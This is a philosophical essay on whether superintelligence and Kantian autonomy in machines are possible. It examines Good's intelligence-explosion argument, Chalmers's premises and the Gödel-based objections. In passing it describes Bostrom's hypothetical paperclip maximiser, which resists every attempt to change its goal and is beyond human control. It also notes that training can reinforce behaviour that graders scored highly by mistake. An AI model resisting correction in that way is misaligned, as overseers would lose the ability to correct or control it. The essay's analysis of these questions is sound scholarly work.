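# Can artificial superintelligence arise, and could machines become rational and autonomous without human design?

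## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical computer system that would far exceed the best human minds in practically every cognitive field. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at everything, including machine design, would design even better machines. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe how the nearer goal of human-level AI moved within a decade from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. Autonomy is a much older idea from moral philosophy that people now try to apply to the same machines. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), held that a moral agent acts on laws that its own reason supplies,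 and he called this autonomy. It is an open question whether anything built in a laboratory could have it.

The question covers three separate claims. The first is that machines could surpass people in ability across domains. The second is that machines could improve their own design without people. This process is called recursive self-improvement when each improved system is better at producing the next. The third is that a machine could be autonomous in Kant's sense. Test scores are evidence about ability and measurements of research output are evidence about self-improvement, but both provide little evidence about autonomy in Kant's sense.

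Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. As an example of ability alone, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible and which resists every attempt to alter that goal. It is more intelligent than any person, but its designers gave it that goal, perhaps by mistake. If its design were also already the best its hardware could support, it could not improve itself either. This example is somewhat contrived, because a system better than people at practically everything would be better at AI research too, and Bostrom himself infers that superintelligence will lead to more advanced superintelligence. But skill at research does not guarantee that there are improvements left to find, or that anyone can afford to find them.

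A system could improve itself without becoming superintelligent. For example, a Go program could rewrite its own network and training procedure every night and keep whichever version wins more games. It could improve for years, with no human involvement after the first day, and still only be able to play Go. Partial cases of self-improvement may already exist. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems are creating or curating better training data for the next generation of models, which does not require superintelligence.

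Kant held that ordinary people have autonomy in his sense, though they are neither superintelligent nor able to redesign their brains. He addressed the moral law to all rational beings, not only humans. His definition, taken by itself, therefore allows for a slow machine with no talent for programming that binds itself by a law of its own reason. The rest of his philosophy may or may not allow for such a machine.

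These claims often appear together in the literature. Sahu (2021), in *The Kantian Notion of Freedom and Autonomy of Artificial Agency*, starts from a claim he attributes to AI scientists, that an artificial superintelligence could defeat human intelligence and would have the autonomy to build AI machines without human intervention. He then asks whether an intelligent machine could be autonomous in Kant's sense. The meaning of "autonomy" changes between the claim and the question, from acting without human intervention to reason giving itself the law. The paper brings all the questions together and shows how easily an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

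### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, matches a capable person across the range of cognitive tasks, but sources differ on whom to compare it with. Genewein and colleagues use the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2024. On this scale, a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one above every human. The reference group matters because the median human cannot translate Finnish at all, so matching the median human at that task is trivial, while matching the median Finnish translator is not.

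Other definitions include criteria besides ability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several, including OpenAI's, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition counts only paid tasks and requires the system to operate independently. A system that answered every question better than any expert, but only when asked, would arguably not qualify.

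Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms "the best human brains in practically every field", and he named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. The definition is silent on what the thing is made of. It excludes Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because Deep Blue was good at one narrow thing and even there not vastly better than the best humans. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They manage feats that no individual could, but Bostrom did not think them integrated enough to count as intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single person. (Nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.)

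Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence much more strictly than Bostrom does. Their superintelligence has to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they suggest tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A machine could therefore be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition and fall well short of theirs, so a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the forecaster had in mind.

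Both definitions require breadth. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are each superhuman in a single domain, so Genewein and colleagues exclude them. Real systems are harder to classify because they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AI to be superhuman at many tasks already. They tie their loose notion of intelligence to a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Because the score is an average, a system might score very highly and still be hopeless at, say, judging whom to trust. It would then not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in nearly every field.

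### Two senses of autonomy and two of reason

Engineers use "autonomy" to mean operational autonomy, which is acting for long periods without human supervision or instruction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats its level as the developer's decision, separate from the agent's capability. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving laboratory.

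Kantian autonomy is the will's capacity to bind itself by a law that its own reason gives it. Its opposite is heteronomy, in which the will is determined by something other than its own reason, such as a desire or another person's command. Kant also counted natural causation as heteronomy, since each cause in nature works only because something else sets it working (modernised text, Early Modern Texts).

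A thermostat may hold a room at twenty degrees for ten years without anyone touching it. Operationally, it is about as independent as a device can be. It is also entirely heteronomous, meaning that outside causes determine what it does. Cold bends a metal strip, which closes a circuit and lights the boiler.

Deep Blue did something more like reasoning. It examined enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves and picked the move that its scoring formula rated best. This is instrumental rationality, which means choosing effective means to given ends. Deep Blue's end was to win at chess, and it had no way to evaluate whether that end was worthwhile.

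Suppose a woman borrowed money from a friend, with no witness or written record, and sells her car because she has no other way to repay it. She may do this because word gets around and she will want to borrow again. Her reasoning is then of the same kind as the chess program's, with more variables. Or she may consider the principle, which Kant calls a maxim, that she would be acting on if she kept the money, something like "I break my word whenever keeping it would leave me worse off". She asks whether she could will that everyone act on it, and sees that she could not, because nobody would then accept a promise and she could not make one to break. Kant gives a similar example of a man in need who borrows money on a promise he knows he will not keep. The test she applies is the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle: act only on a maxim you can at the same time will as a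 universal law. If that is why she repays the loan, her own reason has supplied the law, against her inclination, and Kant would call her autonomous.

The friend gets the same money either way, so observers cannot tell from conduct alone which kind of reason produced it. This makes Kantian autonomy far harder to test for than operational autonomy, in people as much as in machines.

The disagreement about reason behind this example is older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Account of Reason* (2008) contrasts Kant with the British empiricists, above all David Hume, who called reason "wholly inactive" and gave it a subservient role in morals. Kant granted that much practical thinking is subservient in this way. Its rules, which he called imperatives of skill, concern only how to reach an end, not "whether the end is rational and good" (Lumen Learning, *Groundwork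 of the Metaphysics of Morals*). A doctor's rules for curing a patient and a poisoner's rules for killing one are both of this sort. In Kant's wider notion, reason can also determine conduct by itself, without taking an end from desire. A rational being must also act on its *idea* of a law, whereas a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without any conception of it.

Some writers on AI take autonomy to mean setting one's own goals, not just working unsupervised, but a machine that sets its own goals is not necessarily autonomous in Kant's sense. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, quote a definition from the field under which autonomous agents have goals "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents". *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts weak autonomy, which is choosing the means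 to goals that come from outside, with strong autonomy, which it traces to Kant and which includes defining one's own goals and values. Kant also requires that a self-given law be one that reason can hold valid for every rational being. A person who picks her goals on a whim, or takes them from a craving, generates them from within, but Kant would still call her heteronomous. Hooker and Kim offer the comparison of a child who answers that two plus two is five and defends this as his autonomous choice.

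### Four meanings of "without human design"

A claim that a machine developed something "without human design" can mean at least four things, and it may be true in only one of those senses.

"Without human design" may mean that no one wrote the machine's rules by hand. Programs that learn from data mostly fit this definition, but Deep Blue does not, because its engineers wrote much of the formula it used to score chess positions.

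They may mean that it learned without human examples. A chess program can study the recorded games of masters, or it can start with only the rules and learn by playing against itself. Neither program needs hand-written strategy, but only the self-taught one learns without using human games.

A stricter requirement is that no human chose the learning method. Even the self-taught chess program doesn't meet it, because researchers picked the procedure it uses to adjust itself after each loss. To meet it, a system would have to find its own way of learning, and even then humans might have set up the search that found that method.

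The last possibility is that no human chose its goal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes where an agent's goals came from, which can be construction, training or the agent itself, from who has authority over its behaviour now. It calls an agent autonomous when nobody retains that authority. By this definition, a so-called autonomous car is merely delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An agent whose builder wrote its goals and then gave up all authority over it is autonomous from its first step. Bostrom's paperclip maker is close to that once nobody can stop it, since it is beyond human control but has a goal that a human chose.

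Even all four together do not amount to Kantian autonomy. A mosquito has no human-written rules, human examples, human-chosen learning method or human-chosen goal. Yet Hooker and Kim deny that it acts at all, because chemistry and biology explain everything it does and it would be unreasonable to credit it with reasons. Whether the presence of human design rules out Kantian autonomy is a harder question, which Sahu's paper also raises.

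### How a language model is made

Much of the current argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build these models in stages, and people determine different things about them at each stage.

The longest stage is pretraining. Developers choose a network design, usually some version of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Developers gather a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and cut it into short pieces called tokens. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An automatic procedure calculates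 which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns regularities of grammar and chemistry that nobody programmed in, because they help it predict the next token.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To make it answer questions, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores. The model makes several attempts at a problem, often with long written working. A grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be an answer key, a set of tests that code must pass, or another model that predicts which answers people would prefer. At this stage the model can find methods that no example showed it. Genewein and colleagues suggest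 that systems may relieve a coming shortage of good human text by generating their own training data through interaction with simulations and the real world.

Developers add tools last. They connect the model to ordinary software that scans its output for commands, such as to search the web or run a program, carries them out, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. Repeating this loop many times turns a text predictor into an agent that can work for hours. The model's weights usually don't change during this process.

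Such a model meets the four meanings of "without human design" to different degrees. It works largely without hand-written rules, though developers do write instructions for it. Its initial training depends on human examples, but graders partly replace these in later training. People still choose the learning method, which consists of the network design, the penalty and the procedure that adjusts the weights. AI systems now do some of that research, but Genewein and colleagues describe its automation as only just beginning.

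Humans only partly design a model's goals. Developers choose the grader and users set the task, but training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that the grader scored highly by mistake. A model can therefore end up with tendencies that no person chose. In that limited sense it may already have aims that no human designed, though Kant would still class them as heteronomous, because the model's own reason did not supply them either.

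## The argument that machines can surpass human intelligence

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded from this that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Much of his paper is about how the brain might store and recall meaning, because he thought designers would need to understand more about the brain, or about human thought, before they could build such a machine.

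The definition implies that the machine could design better machines, but not that an explosion would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a counterexample in *The Singularity*. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, that successor designs one 5% more intelligent, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Good gave no reason to think the gains would stay large. He also assumed that the machines would actually do the designing and that each round would be quick.

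In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers recounts that a teacher in the audience at one of his talks pointed out that Good's reasoning seems to work for teaching too. A superteacher would be someone we train to surpass all existing teachers at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion, which few people would expect. Chalmers suggests several possible flaws in the teaching argument. Ordinary teacher training may never produce a superteacher, a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains have limited capacity. Defenders of Good's argument have to explain why machine design is different.

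### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers restated Good's argument in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is called human-level AI here. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is then:

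1. Before long there will be human-level AI.
2. Once there is human-level AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

He calls the premises equivalence, extension and amplification. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as nuclear war, that prevents intelligent systems, including people, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems.

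These time limits are deliberately loose. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

### Equivalence: emulating a brain

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise is that people could copy a brain. (He also argues that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence then human designers can too, but by 2012 he gave this argument a secondary role.) The emulation argument has three steps:

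1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
3. An emulated brain would be human-level AI.

The assumption about physics is that everything in the brain follows the laws of nature, as every other organ appears to. It would be false if a nonphysical mind intervened in the brain's workings, and human-level AI might then be impossible if nobody could reproduce that mind's contribution. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

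The assumption about computation is that a computer can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy, and can therefore simulate anything made up of them. The simulation doesn't have to be exact. A weather simulation diverges from the real weather within weeks but still produces realistic weather. Similarly, an emulated brain could make different choices from the original person and still be just as intelligent.

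Computing power is a bigger problem. No foreseeable computer could track every molecule in a brain, so emulation is practical only if a coarser description, such as one of cells and their connections, is good enough. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers replied that by 2100 people will more than likely be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well. He allowed another century for any other structure that matters, and a third century for the body and its environment. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

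The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, an ordinary computer could not emulate a brain. But engineers might still build a device that uses the same processes, and Chalmers's argument does not require the AI to be a computer. (Arguments from Gödel's theorem that people surpass all machines are a separate matter.)

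The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object to the third step, arguing that an emulation could behave exactly like a person without having a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. This is reasonable when the question is about ability, because a system that produces superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. However, the argument does not show that machines could have Kantian autonomy, because behaviour alone cannot establish it.

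Other critics worried that an AI would lack something human intelligence depends on. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield emphasised understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen emphasised the body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn emphasised culture. Chalmers replied that if a body and a culture are necessary, people can simulate them too, or put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems. I think this reply succeeds, though providing a body and a culture would make the project more expensive.

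### Extension: improving the method

Chalmers supports the extension premise with the idea of an extendible method. A method of building intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to build more intelligent ones. If people build human-level AI with an extendible method, they can improve the method and build AI+. This follows from the definition, so the only question is whether the method will be extendible.

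Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be improved to create greater intelligence. The standard method is to have a baby, and Chalmers points out that better sex does not lead to smarter babies. Brain emulation has a similar problem. Once an emulation of an average person's brain is accurate enough to match that person's intelligence, a more detailed scan doesn't make it any smarter.

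There is a gap between the first two premises because the best argument that human-level AI is possible relies on brain emulation, which may not be extendible beyond human-level intelligence. Chalmers fills this gap in two ways. First, emulated researchers could run on fast hardware or in large numbers and experiment on copies of themselves, so they would probably help people find an extendible method. Second, he thinks that if human-level AI is possible at all, machine learning or artificial evolution should be able to produce it. Both are extendible because people can improve the algorithm and run it for longer. This second claim is plausible, but the emulation argument doesn't support it, so it needs separate evidence about what learning systems can do.

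The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough, because more intelligent systems would then invent new methods. But he defines human-level AI as at least matching an average person and AI+ as surpassing the most intelligent one, so the extension he calls small must cover the whole upper half of the human range.

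One could also reject the extension premise by claiming that humans are already near the limit of possible intelligence, or that there is no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that evolution happened to stop so close to a maximum. He adds that designers don't have to proceed by small improvements, since they can identify a promising design quite different from existing ones and go straight to it.

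### Amplification: the induction and its assumption

The amplification premise is a more careful version of Good's argument. AI₁ is the first AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ, and one system is significantly more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. Chalmers assumes that a system significantly more intelligent than another can create something significantly more intelligent than anything the other could create.

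AI₁ is significantly more intelligent than AI₀, so it can create something significantly more intelligent than anything AI₀ could create. Since AI₀ created AI₁, AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁ itself. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can create AI₃, and so on by mathematical induction, until enough steps of size δ add up to AI++.

McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that δ has a fixed size in his argument, so the steps cannot shrink. This is correct, but the argument then depends on the assumption that each system can take another full step. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If δ is a ratio of 1.1, meaning that each system is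 10% more intelligent than the last, then 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who would design "nothing of importance". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this example is about design ability, not intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Thorstad also argues that one early success is weak evidence about whether growth would continue. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that his argument may depend largely on proportionality, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

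The conclusion also depends on how we measure intelligence. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, for example, a hundredfold increase is only two units. Chalmers therefore suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, on a scale that fits our intuitions. It is not obvious that such a scale exists.

### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Kelly (2017), a technology writer, argues that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this point in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, where they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally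 plausible one would give it a very different score. They point out that if intelligence has no linear ordering, whatever grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion cannot be intelligence.

Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this doesn't show the models match people in general, because puzzle-solving may correlate with broader abilities in humans without doing so in machines. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, as long as its architecture differs from ours.

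I don't think this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. If one system is better than another at everything, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in practically every field, is close to this and needs no overall score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any system will meet it, but that is a prediction about what people will build. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, grants that intelligence is not a simple scalar quantity, but denies that this is a reason to expect AI to stall near the human level (*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*).

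The objection is a more serious problem for the induction, which needs steps of a definite size. Chalmers anticipated this and offered a version that does not mention intelligence and instead uses two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is a capacity we care about that correlates with G. He suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H.

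More precisely, let G(x) be a positive number that measures how much of the capacity x has, and let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x could create. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if:

- G′(us) > G(us), so we can create a system with more G than we have.
- For us and the systems that descend from us, whenever G(a) > G(b), G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

If we build AI₁ with δ times our own G, where δ is greater than 1, then by the second condition G′(AI₁) is at least δ × G′(us). Since we could create AI₁, G′(us) is at least G(AI₁). So AI₁ can create a system with at least δ × G(AI₁), which is δ² times our own G. After *n* generations, G is at least δⁿ times our own, so it explodes. H also explodes if, for every level of H, some sufficiently high level of G guarantees it.

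This is an improvement, because it is easier to compare two systems' programming ability than their intelligence. Part of the measurement problem remains, because the second condition compares ratios, so someone has to say what it means for one system to be twice as good a programmer as another. Whether G correlates with anything important is also an empirical question. A series of ever better programmers might get no better at making peace, for example. Chalmers accepts this, but notes that G only has to correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H. A great designer of machines might not be happy but might still be able to design happy machines.

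The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried instead that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too anthropocentric. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so explosive growth in it would still matter enormously.

### Defeaters

Even if every capacity in the argument exists, it may go unused. Chalmers divides the possible reasons into situational defeaters (unfavourable circumstances) and motivational defeaters (a lack of will or a contrary will).

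Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of resources. Most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or something else they need, and Chalmers grants that this one could too, though he expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+. He admits that the line between lacking a capacity and lacking the resources to use it is blurry. The argument tells us less if a shortage of chips or money counts as a defeater, because it could then be sound even if such a shortage prevented superintelligence.

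Motivational defeaters could arise among people or machines. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might ban it. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they generally agreed that the US government would not prevent the research, because a foreign power might then build AI+ first. An AI+ might also decline to create a successor, because people designed it that way or because it realised that a more capable successor would not serve its interests. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating better AI could overcome such reluctance if it came first, but other AI+ systems might be able to stop it if it came later. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but finds it far from obvious that there will be any.

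The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), argues that a defeater is predictable. He thinks Chalmers's reasoning proves too much, since it would imply that the singularity (the intelligence explosion) has already happened. His argument draws on Bostrom's simulation argument. If superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they will probably run many simulated worlds, so most beings like us will be simulated and we probably are too. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Prinz adds that we may destroy ourselves first, through disease, environmental damage or weapons.

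Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably leave most of their simulations unobserved and collect the statistics at the end, and that an unobserved simulation poses little danger to them. Both sides are guessing at the motives of hypothetical beings, so I would not put much weight on either. Prinz's prediction does not contradict Chalmers's conclusion, which is only that there will be superintelligence absent defeaters, but it does show that this conclusion is far from a forecast.

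### What possibility requires and what speed requires

Superintelligence is possible if people can build human-level AI and if much greater intelligence can exist and be reached from there. The emulation argument supports the first condition well. The second has weaker support, mainly that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the maximum possible intelligence. In 2012 Chalmers conceded that he had no knockdown argument that superintelligence (AI++) is possible. He added that greater speed and numbers might be nearly enough, even without better thinking. A being that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in five years would be as far above us as we are above dogs, and perhaps mice.

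For superintelligence to be possible, proportionality need not hold at every step, since people could in principle get there slowly through their own research. Defeaters need not be absent either. A rapid intelligence explosion requires proportionality at every step, no defeaters, and an extendible method that people find soon.

It also requires each generation to be quick, which the induction does not establish. Suppose again that each system is 10% more intelligent than the last, so that a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, and that the first generation takes a year. If every generation takes a year, the increase takes 49 years. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, it takes over a thousand years, and if each is 10% faster, it takes about eleven. Chalmers has to add a premise to get "soon after", which is that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain.

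The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, so even 300 years would add only 90 points and yield AI+ at best. Chalmers's conclusion is therefore interesting only if intelligence grows quickly. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claims about how their intelligence would grow.

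## Claimed proofs that machines cannot match human reason

Chalmers's argument starts from the premise that people can build human-level AI. That premise would be false if human reason could do something no machine could, and several writers claim to have proved that it can. A sound proof would outweigh any test result, because it would apply to all future machines as well as the ones tested.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

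In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements. A formal system is consistent if its rules never yield both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that for any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove.

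Gödel found such a statement by coding formulas as numbers, so that a formula about numbers can also be about formulas. For a system S, he constructed a formula G that amounts to "S cannot prove this formula". Suppose S could prove G. Checking a proof is simple arithmetic once formulas are numbers, so S could also prove that G has a proof in S, which contradicts G. Therefore, if S is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true because that is what it states.

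Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that no machine is an adequate model of the mind:

1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel formula that the machine cannot produce as true.
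3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and is not that machine.

The missing formula can be added to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged machine has a new Gödel formula of its own. Lucas pointed out that this remains true even if the machine keeps adding such formulas forever by a rule. Alan Turing had objected that a person can outdo only one machine at a time. Lucas thought this irrelevant because someone who believes the mind is a machine has to specify one machine that matches it, and he argued that whichever one they specify will fail.

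The third premise is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* S is consistent, G is true, and any ordinary system of arithmetic can prove that conditional too. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the system cannot prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G. The person therefore outdoes the machine only if she knows that its system is consistent. If the claim being tested is that she *is* the machine, she must know that she herself is consistent. Lucas admitted that "there is no absolute proof of this".

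The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine can prove its own Gödel formula, and Lucas's argument doesn't apply to it. Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would produce any statement at all. He added that we must assume our own consistency if thought is to be possible. Even if we must assume it, that doesn't make it true. Lucas himself noted that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking, turned out to be inconsistent.

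The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a different difficulty, which Paul Benacerraf raised in 1967. Writing down a system's Gödel formula requires understanding the system in detail. If the mind is a very complicated formal system, people may never understand it well enough to find the formula they supposedly can't prove. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help.

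Penrose's belief that the brain uses processes no algorithm can reproduce rests largely on a similar argument. In his 1994 version, he supposes that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. Let F′ be F plus the assumption that she is F. She knows that her reasoning is sound, or leads only to truths, so she concludes that F′ is sound too. She can then see that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. But F′ captures her reasoning, so it can prove its own Gödel formula, which is impossible. Penrose concludes that no formal system captures her reasoning.

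Penrose's argument still depends on the claim that we know we are sound. Chalmers thinks this is its most vulnerable step, and he argues that the claim leads to a contradiction by itself. McDermott pointed out that nobody refuted Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that only their "unassailable" beliefs have to be sound. McDermott found this too vague, and it is hard to see how a mathematician could know in advance which of her beliefs will never need correcting.

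In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about equations in whole numbers that no human proof could ever settle. Lucas thought it clear that Gödel rejected the second possibility. However, the theorem doesn't rule out either one, so the argument establishes only that at least one of them is true.

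Even if Lucas were right, superintelligence would still be possible. He granted that a machine might outperform people in nearly all respects and still have its one weakness. He also allowed that a complicated enough construction of valves and relays might have a mind of its own, though he would not then have called it a machine. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord similarly argued that human thought exceeds what a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do. Chalmers replies that systems within the limits of a Turing machine can differ enormously in intelligence, and that Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is near the top of that range.

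### Whether learning human behaviour is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) assumes, unlike Lucas, that cognition is a form of computation. It claims to prove that learning from data cannot produce human-like cognition in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample pairs of situations and human behaviours from a distribution D. The data contain no errors, and any learning method is allowed, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that:

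Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and A only has to beat that by a small margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed *d*. The engineer only has to succeed with a probability that is not negligible, rather than every time.

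A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n³. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* describes intractable problems as consuming astronomical resources for all but trivially small inputs. When *n* is 100, a computer performing a billion steps a second needs a thousandth of a second for n³ steps and about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ. The formal claim is that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody has shown to be tractable. Most computer scientists believe these problems are intractable, but nobody has proved it.

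The proof is a reduction. It shows that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is samples of binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether some efficient program of limited size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

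Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run it several times, and test the best resulting program on new samples. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and if not, the second. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

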